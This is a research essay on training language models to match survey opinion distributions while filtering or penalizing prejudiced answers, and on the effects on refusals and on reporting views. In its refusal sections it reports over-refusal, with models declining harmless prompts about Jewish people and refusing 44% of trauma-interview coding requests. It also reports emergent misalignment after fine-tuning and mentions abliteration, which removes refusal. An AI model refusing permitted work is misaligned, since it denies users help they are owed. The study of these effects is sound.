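If safety training only suppressed unpopular answers, removing it should make a model better at predicting survey responses. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a 2024 election survey in Taiwan. They gave three open models each respondent's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, along with the overall answer shares, and asked the models to predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. They then repeated the test after abliteration,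 which removes the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests.

| Model | Correct on all 14 questions, before and after | Correct on sovereignty, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3%, 45.2% | 28.2%, 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1%, 52.0% | not reported |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6%, 45.4% | 12.0%, 18.5% |

On the sovereignty question, the most politically sensitive item in the set, respondents place themselves between independence and unification with China on a scale from 0 to 10. Safety training seems to have improved gpt-oss's predictions on this item and distorted Gemma3's. Both changes are larger than sampling noise would easily explain with about 600 respondents. But abliteration can damage a model in other ways, so the drop for gpt-oss might reflect that damage rather than the loss of something useful in its safety training.

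The effects on spread were just as mixed. Abliteration reduced the standard deviation of Gemma3's predictions from 67% to 45% of the human figure, but raised gpt-oss's from 85% to 90%. Ku and colleagues recommend checking each model separately, which seems right. Their test concerns a sensitive political position rather than a prejudice. It also scores predictions for individuals, so it provides little evidence about whether the models gave each answer at the right rate.

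Training on survey shares might remove much of this starting bias, but none of these studies tested that. Until a study does, developers should report the probability the model gives to harmful answers minus the share of survey respondents who chose them, keeping the plus or minus sign. Total variation distance and KL divergence don't distinguish a model that exaggerates prejudice from one that understates it, and the two errors need opposite corrections.

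### The survey may be wrong too

So far we have measured faithfulness against the full survey. But people may hide a prejudice from an interviewer, or even on an anonymous form, and a model that matched the survey exactly would then understate the prejudice.

Researchers look for hidden opinions with list experiments. They randomly split respondents into two halves, then show one half a few harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements apply to them, so no individual reveals an opinion. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people presumably agree with the sensitive statement.

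One study of this kind, *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment*, found substantial under-reporting. Its working-paper version describes an experiment that randomly assigned 2,516 Americans to a private, anonymous computer survey or to a "veiled" version that also hid their individual answers. Respondents to the veiled version were 67% more likely to disapprove of having an openly gay manager. If the neighbourhood question understated prejudice by the same ratio, the true harmful mass would be about 33% instead of 20%. But the sample was not representative, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio on another question.

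The wider literature gives much weaker support. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases, covering prejudice as well as topics such as vote buying and turnout. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects several of the published figures, reports that people if anything over-reported racist attitudes when asked directly, by about 4 percentage points (95% interval −2.4 to 9.5). For attitudes towards gay people and for religious prejudice, the average bias was not distinguishable from zero.

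List experiments are also imprecise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a study with 1,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if the bias exceeds 16 points. The method may also fail on prejudice in particular. *A Scent of Strategy*, by Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona, describes a 2020 experiment on anti-immigrant sentiment with 1,965 people in Spain. Left-leaning respondents gave a lower average count when the list included the sensitive statement, which taken literally means that a negative share of them agreed with it. The researchers think it plausible that some people lowered their count to distance themselves from the statement. If so, the method understates prejudice too, and its agreement with direct questions is less reassuring.

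Some surveys probably understate some prejudices, but a developer has no general way to correct for this. Hidden prejudice would affect the filtered target too. Suppose that 30% of respondents chose "disagree", but a sixth of them (5% of all respondents) really want the minority out. The acceptable answers should then be 50% and 25%, which rescale to 66.7% and 33.3%. The filter instead gives 62.5% and 37.5%, because it counts the hidden 5% as tolerant, and rescaling increases their weight by a quarter. An absolute cap on the probability the model gives to harmful answers is less sensitive to this problem, because the developer chooses the cap without relying on the survey.

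### Editing some questions and leaving the rest

A developer will probably edit only a few questions. Of SubPOP's 3,229 training questions, perhaps 100 have an answer that most people would call prejudiced. The model's answers to the rest, and to questions outside the survey, will depend on how survey training generalizes.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, by Nelson Jo, provides the most direct evidence. Jo trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open chat model, on 70% of the questions in OpinionQA. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 for the untrained model across the whole dataset and 0.13 for the trained model on questions it had not seen. Some of this improvement may have little to do with opinions. Adjusting the randomness of the untrained model's answers by the same amount for every question reduced the distance to 0.17, more than half of the gain.

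In a second experiment, Jo trained on one topic at a time, such as religion, gender or politics, and tested on the others. Nearly every combination improved. Learning a more realistic spread of answers could also explain part of this, but the gains were largest between clearly related topics. For example, training on politics or COVID-19 helped with questions about trust in institutions. This suggests the model was also learning something about what the population believes.

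The side effects were harder to predict. Training on opinions lowered the model's accuracy on almost all of the 15 general-knowledge subjects that Jo plotted, possibly because both tasks use lettered options. It did not visibly change the model's written answers to eight test questions. A separate model trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud* did better on general knowledge but worse at writing, cutting off about a third of its stories and often telling jokes without a punchline.

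If survey training transfers between questions in this way, leaving the neighbourhood question out of the data will not keep the model from learning the answer, because it can infer much of the town's prejudice from questions about immigration, discrimination law and intermarriage. The same inference works against a filter, since the model is trained on one question edited to show no segregationists and on thousands of unedited questions that reflect the town's actual views. If the neighbourhood question is rephrased, the model could well reproduce some of the deleted prejudice.

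In the other direction, the edits could make the model too tolerant on questions that nobody marked as harmful. If the filtered model underestimates opposition to a law against housing discrimination, a political researcher would get a wrong forecast on a legitimate policy question. A penalty that leaves more of the original answers in place should cause less of this error. But when both methods leave the same harmful mass, there is no obvious reason for them to differ, because with yes-or-no labels they train towards the same shares.

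Nobody seems to have measured either effect. A developer could measure them by training a second model on the unedited survey and comparing it with the filtered model on questions left out of both models' training, including rephrasings of the edited ones. Comparing the filtered model only with the survey would mix the effect of the edits with ordinary training error. In Jo's experiment, that error was still more than half of the untrained model's error.

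## Effects on refusal

The fidelity scores in the last section do not count cases where a model declines to answer a survey question. Both filtering and the harm penalty can change how often a model declines.

### Skipped questions, refusals and caveats

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 opinion questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and compared their answers with those of 50,116 people. The median person answered every question. The two questions people skipped most often were about where they stood between left and right (14.9% gave no valid answer) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). For each question, at least one model refused all 20 times. Overall, refusals and unusable answers ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

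People and models leave some of the same questions unanswered, though probably for different reasons. A person may have no opinion on harassment claims or may prefer not to share one. A model declines because its training made refusal a likely response to this kind of prompt. A respondent's refusal is information about the population, so a developer can keep it in the target as the "Refused" option. Model refusals provide no such information, and the usual method of reading q, the model's answer distribution, from the option letters doesn't record them.

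A model can also answer with a caveat. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) defines a partial refusal as a response that does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer or an ethical remark. On the neighbourhood question, a model might say that it would keep the minority out, then add that many people find this discriminatory. This response should count towards the harmful mass because it still gives the prejudiced answer.

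Counting caveats as refusals can also hide a difference between groups. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small open models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to someone with a history of mental illness, and varied whether the person was American or North Korean. Two of the models never refused. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 times when the person was American. Among the responses that contained an answer, 8 about North Koreans and 28 about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI. Adding these disclaimers to the refusals gives 51 for North Koreans and 48 for Americans, which almost eliminates the gap.

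### Truncation and censoring

Filtering deletes the prejudiced 20% of survey answers and scales "strongly disagree" up from 50% to 62.5%. Statisticians call this truncation, which means leaving out every value beyond some limit without recording how many there were. A developer could instead censor the survey, which means recording how many such values there were but not exactly what they were. The model would then be trained to answer "strongly disagree" 50% of the time and "disagree" 30% of the time, and to decline the other 20% of the time.

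The censored target reflects the frequencies of residents' answers more accurately than the filtered target. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), the residents' average is 1.75, while the filtered target's average is 1.375. Someone who knows which answers the refusals in the censored target replace can work out that the residents' average lies between 1.7 and 1.9, depending on how many of the missing answers were "strongly agree".

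Censoring also preserves comparisons between groups. Filtering reduced the total variation distance between the older and younger residents from 0.40 to 0.27 and increased the distance between the two nearly identical groups from 0.06 to 0.60. Censoring leaves both distances unchanged. The result is the same whether the developer censors before or after pooling groups, and censoring never leaves a few respondents to represent everyone.

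These advantages depend on somebody counting the refusals. If a researcher drops them and recalculates the percentages, "strongly disagree" is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and the censored target matches the filtered one. Kashif and colleagues point out that bias audits often discard refusals before scoring. When they instead gave every refusal to seven scoring tools, including word lists, a toxicity classifier and language models acting as judges, none identified the difference in refusal rates. One word list had scored the answers about North Koreans as 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, which made the group that the model refused more often look better treated. Another list seemed to detect the gap, but only because its software matched the listed word "can" in "I can't". The evidence comes from one small model that refuses, and prompts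 about North Korea may trigger refusals related to sanctions. But the tools score one response at a time, and a gap in refusal rates only shows up across many responses.

A censored model would, by design, refuse five times as often when answering for older residents as for younger ones, and anyone who knew how the developer built the target could read each refusal as a prejudiced answer. This would suit a survey researcher who wants to count prejudiced answers, but it would work poorly in a chat assistant, because one user in five would get a refusal for no visible reason and most of them would get an answer by asking again. With a harmful mass of 95%, the censored model would refuse 19 times out of 20, whereas a filtered model would always answer but would present the opinions of the remaining 5% as the group's.

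For simulation, a separate option such as "answer withheld" seems better than an ordinary refusal. It keeps withheld answers from being counted with the real refusals, which came from about 1% of respondents. It might also avoid teaching the model to decline questions about minorities, although I know of no test of this.

### How a penalty can raise refusals

A harm penalty can unintentionally have an effect similar to deliberate censoring. If refusal is one of the possible outputs and has no harm score, both KL solutions scale up its probability along with those of the acceptable answers.

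The effect is tiny when the survey is the reference. With a 1% refusal rate, a reverse-KL penalty of λ = 4 raises refusals to about 1.2%. It can be large when the reference is a chat model that already refuses often. Suppose such a model declines the neighbourhood question 40% of the time and otherwise answers as the residents do. Asked to play a committed segregationist, it declines 30% of the time, gives a prejudiced answer 65% of the time and gives a tolerant one 5% of the time. This table shows the best distributions under reverse KL, with and without a second penalty on refusing:

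| Prompt | Penalties | Acceptable | Harmful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | none | 48% | 12% | 40% |
| | harm 4 | 54.4% | 0.2% | 45.3% |
| | harm 4, refusal 2 | 89.5% | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| | harm 4, refusal 4 | 98.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Segregationist persona | none | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| | harm 4 | 13.8% | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| | harm 4, refusal 2 | 48.8% | 11.6% | 39.6% |
| | harm 4, refusal 4 | 74.2% | 17.7% | 8.2% |

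On the plain question, the harm penalty raises refusals by only five points, and a modest penalty on refusing more than reverses the increase. Refusals are much harder to avoid with the segregationist persona. There, the harm penalty cuts prejudiced answers by about 62 points, and 53 of those points become refusals because the model had so few acceptable answers to begin with. Penalizing refusals then brings back some of the prejudiced answers. When the two penalties are equal, the ratio of harmful answers to refusals returns to its original 65 to 30. Raising the harm penalty further would suppress the prejudiced answers again, but the persona would then mostly argue for tolerance, so its answers would be of no use to a researcher.

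Penalizing refusal makes sense for questions that have an acceptable answer the model might plausibly give. For a persona defined by its prejudice, a developer has to choose between a refusal, a prejudiced answer and a false portrayal, whatever pair of weights they use.

A penalty on refusals can work only if the loss includes refusals. SubPOP's loss covers only the letters of the answer options, so a refusal penalty added to it would affect the survey's "Refused" option but not written refusals in conversation. Nobody seems to have measured how a harm penalty on survey targets changes written refusals.

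### Why refusal rates are a poor test

A developer comparing a filtered model with a penalized one can't assume that the one that refuses more is safer. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on nine kinds of bias, using seven tasks and about 45,000 prompts. In the decision-making task, the model had to choose between members of two groups, for example whether a Brahmin or a Chamar should lead a temple committee. (Brahmins are traditionally at the top of the Indian caste system, and Chamars near the bottom.) On average, the models refused 16.1% of these prompts. When they answered, they chose the stereotyped option 98% of the time.

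Refusals reduced the number of stereotyped choices by about a sixth, but almost all the remaining answers were stereotyped. GPT-5.4-mini refused more than average, at 22.9%, and every answer it gave was stereotyped. The prompts offer a choice of only two groups, which probably raises the share of stereotyped answers. As Kumar and colleagues say, an ideal model would reject the premise.

They interpret their results as showing that safety training teaches models to refuse obvious tests of bias, while the stereotypes remain and appear in less obvious ones. The results support the first claim better than the second. On the less obvious test, in which models completed a sentence, refusals fell to 9.7%, but the stereotyped share of answers also fell, to 81.5%. For GPT-5.4-mini, that share fell from 100% to 57%. The study does show that a model's refusal rate and the content of its answers can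 vary separately.

A survey model could also appear less prejudiced only because it refuses more often. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to the neighbourhood question are prejudiced, and it then starts refusing half the time. If its mix of opinions stays the same, only 10% of all its responses are now prejudiced, but the figure returns to 20% if a user rewords the question and the refusals stop. A model that always answers, and is prejudiced 10% of the time, has the same overall rate but would not get worse in this way. Developers should therefore report the refusal rate along with the prejudiced share of all responses and of answers alone.

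Kumar and colleagues also found that the models refused more often when a description was insulting than when it was flattering. Asked to fill in the caste that fitted a negative word such as "polluted", the models refused 8.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for positive words such as "pure". When they did answer, they nearly always chose the expected caste in both cases. A harmful set could easily miss prejudice worded as praise in the same way. A developer who would mark "women make worse business executives" as harmful might hesitate over "men make better business executives", which is how the surveys word it.

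### Refusing harmless questions

Extra refusals matter more when models also decline harmless prompts, and Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that many do. They ran 21 open models on four sets of safety prompts and used other language models to classify each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. On one set that covers many social groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, compared with 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. When a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, a closely related model declined to say anything that might seem discriminatory.

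Rates like these would carry over into a penalized survey model if the developer used such a chat model as the reference. Starting from a refusal rate of 16.3%, with a fifth of the remaining answers harmful, a reverse-KL penalty of λ = 4 would raise refusals to 19.5%. The increase is small, but the starting rate was already too high, and the added refusals would fall mainly on questions about the groups the penalty is supposed to protect. Khorramrouz and Levy found similar unevenness with requests that really were malicious. Across three well-known models, refusals were most common when the target was Jewish, Muslim, Mexican or transgender, and least common for targets such as Americans and Taoists.

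High refusal rates do not seem to make models much safer. Across Al Hasan and Biswas's 21 models, the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones was −0.03. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied unsafely with 0.16% of harmful ones, while the rates for Airavata, an Indian model, were 40.7% and 11.7%. So a developer should not accept more refusals in order to lower the harmful mass.

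Refusals can make a model nearly useless for research on prejudice. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) describes using language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average. They often refused passages about race, and they almost always refused when the transcript contained a racial slur, even if the speaker did not mean it as an insult. A survey researcher could have the same problem when using a model to sort written explanations of the neighbourhood answers.

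### Whether the full target weakens other refusals

Training on the complete survey could instead make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests unrelated to surveys, because it teaches the model to give answers it used to avoid.

Fine-tuning is likely to weaken refusal somewhat, whatever the data contain. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models complied with more harmful requests after training on maths problems, sentiment labels or code, and that mixing in harmful examples made the problem worse. A filter would at best prevent the additional damage from harmful examples. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025) examined the closest case to survey training, models fine-tuned to reflect particular human values. These models were more prone to harmful behaviour than models without fine-tuning, but on standard safety tests they were only slightly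 riskier than models fine-tuned on other things. This suggests that most of the loss of safety in that study came from fine-tuning itself.

Removing every bad example does not guarantee a good result either. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs in which choosing by sex is normal, such as selecting animals for breeding. The pairs contained nothing objectionable, since the researchers had already removed the few that an automated judge flagged. Before and after training, they asked the models about the treatment of men and women, including at work. The judge rated 0.6–3.4% of the responses as misaligned before training, depending on the model, and 29.2–51.1% afterwards.

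The damage was narrow and barely changed results on general safety tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss it. In a parallel experiment on privacy, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 good examples from the affected area returned the models to about their original performance.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to surveys. Bakman and colleagues wrote their test questions to closely resemble the training questions, and the effect shrank but did not vanish when they reworded the test questions. They also trained on written answers rather than answer shares, and measured bad advice rather than lost refusals. But one of their experiments resembles a survey. They picked 391 harmless questions from an existing training set, all of which involve choosing among options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a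 flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more misaligned answers to questions such as which type of job applicant to avoid than models trained on a random selection from the same set. Survey training consists of thousands of questions that involve choosing among options. The World Values Survey, for instance, lists heavy drinkers as well as immigrants among the neighbours people might not want. Even if a filter deleted every answer that names immigrants, the model might still learn to pick unwanted neighbours from a list.

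The remedy works with either method. A developer can add a few dozen acceptable answers about the groups at risk to a filtered data set, or add labelled questions about those groups to the harm penalty. Either way, someone has to guess where the problem will appear.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four large models on code with security flaws, and separately on secure code. Each model then answered a 30-item moral questionnaire as 100 different personas, ten times per item. GPT-4o originally gave one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on the flawed code and 48% after training on the secure code. Averaged over the comparisons between models, the forward KL from the original answers was 2.03 bits with the flawed code and 0.57 bits with the secure code. Repeated answers from the same persona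 also became less consistent. On the paper's measure, consistency fell by an average of 75% with the flawed code and 60% with the secure code.

The inconsistency would not worry a survey developer much, because a model that matches a divided population is supposed to vary its answers. The drift to the extremes would matter more, since it could turn "agree" into "strongly agree" on the neighbourhood question. Training directly on answer shares should correct this drift for the questions in the data, but nothing corrects it for other questions or for personas the survey does not cover. Costa and Vicente did not measure refusals, but the harmful content clearly affected alignment on open-ended questions. GPT-4.1's alignment score on these fell from 93 to 42 out of 100 after training on the flawed code, but was 94 after training on the secure code.

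Training on prejudiced survey answers may do less damage than training on flawed code. In the code data, the assistant produces the harmful output and nothing in the prompt explains why. SubPOP's prompts name the group that is answering, so the model can learn to attribute a segregationist answer to some Southerners, for example, rather than to the assistant. If this limits the damage, a developer who trains a chat model on the whole population's answers without naming a group loses that protection.

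A weak harm penalty doesn't fully remove the risk either. If a chat model gives prejudiced answers to the neighbourhood question 1% of the time, training it with forward KL and λ = 4 will push that share up towards 4.1%. To keep the share from rising, the developer would have to filter the target or set a cap of 1% or lower.

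## Describing views the model should not endorse

Filtering and the harm penalty both aim to change a model's own answers, but they may also make it worse at describing other people's answers. How much worse depends on how much of the same internal processing the model uses for both.

### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. In the same way, a resident who says "We should keep them out" uses those words, and a journalist who quotes the resident mentions them.

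Language models have often confused mentioning a hateful or false statement with using it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on replies that challenge hateful or false posts and often repeat part of them. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It classified 9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful, while Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, flagged 20%. GPT-4's error rate also varied with the group under attack, from 12% for replies about Jewish people to under 1% for those about migrants.

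Such errors matter once a developer extends a filter or penalty from option letters to written answers. If the classifier marks "a fifth of residents would keep the minority out" as harmful, the filter deletes a true report and the penalty teaches the model not to write it. Neutral reports may be especially at risk. On misinformation, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when the reply condemned the claim with words such as "fake" or "misleading", which a plain account of a poll lacks. Better instructions help a lot. When Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction in the prompt, gave examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 flagged only 1.6% of the replies to hate speech, and the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. Newer models probably need less help, but developers often score training data with smaller, cheaper classifiers.

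A survey developer has to ask whether a reply presents a view as the speaker's own, and whether that speaker is the model or a character. The philosophers' distinction between using and mentioning words doesn't quite match this. A report can attribute a belief to others without quoting them, as in "a fifth would keep them out", and an actor who plays a segregationist uses prejudiced words without meaning them.

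### Four prompts about the neighbourhood

Suppose users follow up the neighbourhood question with one of these prompts:

| Prompt | What it asks for | A suitable reply | What the survey target contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you agree?" | The model's own answer | No | The shares of all four answers |
| "Answer as a resident who agrees" | A character's answer | "Agree" or "strongly agree", if the developer permits such characters | The ratio of those two answers, 3 to 1 |
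| "What share agree?" | A fact about the residents | About 20% | The number itself |
| "Why do they agree?" | The residents' reasons | Reasons attributed to the residents, with corrections of any false claims | Nothing |

Filtering and penalties suit "Do you agree?" best, since it asks only for the model's own opinion.

A prompt that asks the model to play a character who agrees with the view is harder to handle. Among residents who agree, the target is 75% "agree" and 25% "strongly agree", so every answer in it is harmful. If a developer trained on this prompt, a filter would remove every answer, and rescaling what remained would mean dividing zero by zero. A reverse-KL penalty would change nothing, because every other answer has a target share of zero, and giving it any probability would make the mismatch infinite. A forward-KL penalty would have an effect once its weight λ exceeded 1,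 reducing the total probability of the harmful answers to 1/λ. With λ = 4, a character who agrees by definition would disagree three times out of four. Such prompts therefore need either the full target or a rule against playing the character.

"What share agree?" has a correct answer, so a model that says "nobody" has made a factual error.

The survey recorded answers without reasons, so a model asked "Why do they agree?" has to rely on what it learned elsewhere, such as from interviews and news stories. The risk is that its reply drops the attribution partway through. If the model writes "newcomers bring crime" instead of "many of them believe that newcomers bring crime," it states the view as its own. A long reply that names the residents only in its opening sentence can read like advocacy by the end.

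### Would a filtered model report zero?

One simple argument against filtering is that it makes the model misreport how common prejudiced views are. The model learns how common each opinion is from its target. In the filtered target, the share who agree with a prejudiced statement is zero, so when a user asks what share of people agree, the model will answer that nobody does.

It is partly true that the model learns how common opinions are. A model could fit SubPOP's answer shares by learning something about each group, or by learning a response pattern that appears only when it is given lettered options. In Jo's experiments, training on one topic improved answers on related ones, which suggests that the model learns at least something about the groups.

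The prompt determines whether the zero is false. The filtered shares are correct for the 800 residents who did not agree, and wrong only for the whole town. If the training prompt specified "a resident who does not want to keep the minority out", the model would learn something true. It would learn nothing about the other 200 residents, but that gap does less harm here than a false statement repeated throughout training.

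A harm penalty causes the same problem to a lesser degree. With forward KL and λ = 1, the model agrees 10.6% of the time. If it reported the shares it produces, it would understate the real figure by almost half. A filtered model and a penalized model with the same probability mass on harmful answers would make the same error.

The step from answering to reporting is the most doubtful, because it assumes that when a model writes "20%", it relies on the same thing that sets its probabilities for the option letters.

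### Stating shares and sampling from them

Meister and colleagues tested that assumption with a biased coin. They told a model how likely heads was and asked it to simulate a flip. Its probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated ones. When they asked it to write out the probabilities instead, it was much more accurate.

Their results on opinion questions follow the same pattern. GPT-4's letter probabilities were less accurate than its written percentages partly because they were too concentrated on one or two answers. Rescaling them with a standard adjustment for randomness halved their average distance from the real answers to 0.273, not much worse than for the written percentages. Meister and colleagues suggest that people who need simulated respondents ask the model for percentages and use a separate random sampler to draw the answers. A survey researcher could do this with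 a chat model that never gives the prejudiced answers, as long as its written percentages remain accurate.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a larger gap on 100 questions from OpinionQA. They had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different personas and compared the totals with Pew's results. The average total variation distance was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model once for the whole population's percentages. Sampling failed mainly because the model hardly varied its answers. They repeated some persona-question pairs 50 times each, and for 57% of those pairs the model gave the same answer every time.

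Across questions, the error in GPT-4o's written percentages had a correlation of 0.008 with the error in its sampled answers. The correlation should be much higher if GPT-4o simply reported the answers it would give, because it would then describe badly the questions on which it samples badly. Even on the 25 questions it described worst, its written percentages were more accurate than its sampled answers.

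The poor sampling seems to come largely from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues asked versions of OLMo-2, an open model released at each stage of training, to sample from a given distribution. The average distance between the model's answers and that distribution was 0.236 for the base model and rose to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after three successive stages. So training can change a model's answers a great deal, yet models that have had such training still describe populations fairly well. A filter could plausibly affect those descriptions more, because it repeatedly teaches the model that one particular answer never occurs, whereas assistant training narrows answers by accident and on every kind of question.

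*Bias Cascade* (2026) extends the comparison from opinions to social effects. It compares how well models judge the direction of an effect with how well they reproduce it in a simulation. Every model did better at judging. GLM-5.3, the best overall, scored 0.847 on judgment and 0.453 on simulation.

Survey training might damage a model's ability to report distributions of views even when prejudice is left in the target. The behaviour-trained models in *BehaviorBench* tend to state distributions worse than they simulate them. One task asked for the distribution of answers to a five-point personality question, given a person's demographics. The average Wasserstein distance of the stated distribution was 0.78 for Centaur-70B, whose training data had not been filtered for prejudice, and 0.51 for Llama 3.3 70B, a general model of the same size. Centaur may also have become worse at following an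 unfamiliar instruction while keeping what it knew about people.

#### What pretraining already provides

Defenders of filtering can reply that the model learned about prejudice from a very large body of pretraining text, long before the survey training. Deleting a few hundred numbers from the survey target should not remove its knowledge that segregationists exist.

A model probably does learn from pretraining that these views exist, and many of the reasons people hold them. The argument is less convincing about how many people hold them, because the model's estimates are closer to educated guesses than to survey results. GPT-4o's average error is 0.22, slightly more than the 0.20 distance between the filtered neighbourhood target and the real survey, so a model could report that nobody agrees and still be about as accurate as GPT-4o usually is. In Meister and colleagues' tests, crowd workers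 who guessed the answers of various groups had an average error of 0.250, against 0.204 for GPT-4 on the same two datasets.

The reply works best for famous survey questions, whose results appear all over the web. It works worst for a small town that only one survey has covered, because the deleted shares may be the model's only source. But a developer can put the published figures in the prompt or let the model look them up, and the model can then easily report them. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to follow a 70–30 split, it chose the more common option in all 200 samples but described the split correctly.

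### Evidence from toxic text

Researchers have tested more directly how filtering affects a model's grasp of harmful material, but they used toxic text rather than survey answers.

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered the data before pretraining. They used Perspective to remove documents above various toxicity scores, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest, and then fine-tuned each one to recognize toxic language. Models trained on more heavily filtered data wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognizing toxicity. The models that recognized it best on every test were trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

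Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up for the missing text, which is evidence against the idea that a model can easily relearn what a filter removed. Some of the loss may come from having less data, since the strictest filter removed 39% of it. Perspective's mistakes may also have contributed. If it flags a fifth of the replies that challenge hate speech, the filter probably removed many texts that explain what is wrong with prejudice. Filtering a survey target is a far smaller intervention, because the model has already read all of that text and the filter removes only some answer shares.

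*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several alternatives to ordinary training on small models with 124 million parameters. A classifier scored every sentence for toxicity. One model trained only on the less toxic documents. Another trained with an unlikelihood loss on the toxic sentences. A third used labelled training, in which a marker before each sentence shows whether it is good or bad, and users later start every request with the good marker.

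Labelled training worked best overall. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and largely preserved general language ability. Filtering was second best at reducing toxicity. The unlikelihood model was the most resistant to prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, but it did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage. Korbak and colleagues did not test whether any of the models could recognize or describe toxic views.

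Their experiment also tested reward-weighted regression, which is closely related to the harm penalty. This method multiplies each sentence's weight in training by an exponential of its reward, here the negative of its toxicity. For a single survey question, it gives the same solution as a reverse-KL harm penalty. Filtering did better in the experiment, because reward-weighted regression reduced toxicity only slightly and general ability considerably. This is the closest available evidence to a direct comparison, but the result may depend on the weight they chose and on how hard the objective was to train. With four lettered answers, a developer can calculate the penalized shares in advance, which removes much of the training difficulty.

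#### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to train a model to recognize toxic text without producing it. Near the end of pretraining for OLMo 1B, a small open model, they replaced about 5% of the remaining data with 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier labelled only 34 million of those tokens as definitely toxic and another 81 million as possibly toxic.

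In one version, they masked the loss on both kinds. The model still read the toxic words and learned to predict the harmless text that followed, but training never rewarded it for producing the toxic words. In the other, they used the unlikelihood penalty to reverse the loss on the definitely toxic tokens. For comparison, they trained one model on all the text as usual and another on only the harmless sentences.

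They then measured how well a simple classifier could identify toxic comments from each model's internal state. The classifier did better with the masked and reversed versions than with the model trained on everything, and those two versions were also much less toxic. Training on the harmless sentences alone did not improve recognition, so the toxic text seems to have helped.

The model trained with the reversed loss was worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts than the masked version. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was 17.91 on these posts, compared with 17.14 for the masked version. Penalizing toxic words apparently made ordinary text from the same forums less likely too. The effect was modest, since the original model, which was not trained on any of the Reddit data, scored 18.78.

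A second experiment is closer to describing a view without voicing it. Wang and colleagues trained models on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the forbidden text. The models then answered questions about the authors:

| Training | Answers that contain an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Loss masked on names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
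| Loss reversed on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model's figure in the first column is high because it copies names from the questions. The masked and reversed models learned most of the facts and usually wrote "he" or "she" instead of the name, but they gave about a fifth to a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the ordinary model.

A survey developer cannot simply copy this method, because when the harmful text is a single option letter at the end of a prompt, nothing follows it for the model to learn from. Masking the loss on that letter is then the same as deleting the answer, and reversing the loss also leads to the filtered target in the ideal case. The method is useful only if text follows the prejudiced answer. With individual survey records, that text could be the same resident's answers to later questions. The model would then learn how people who want the minority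 out tend to answer on housing law or immigration, without being rewarded for predicting the prejudiced answer itself. SubPOP can't be used this way because it contains group shares rather than individual records.

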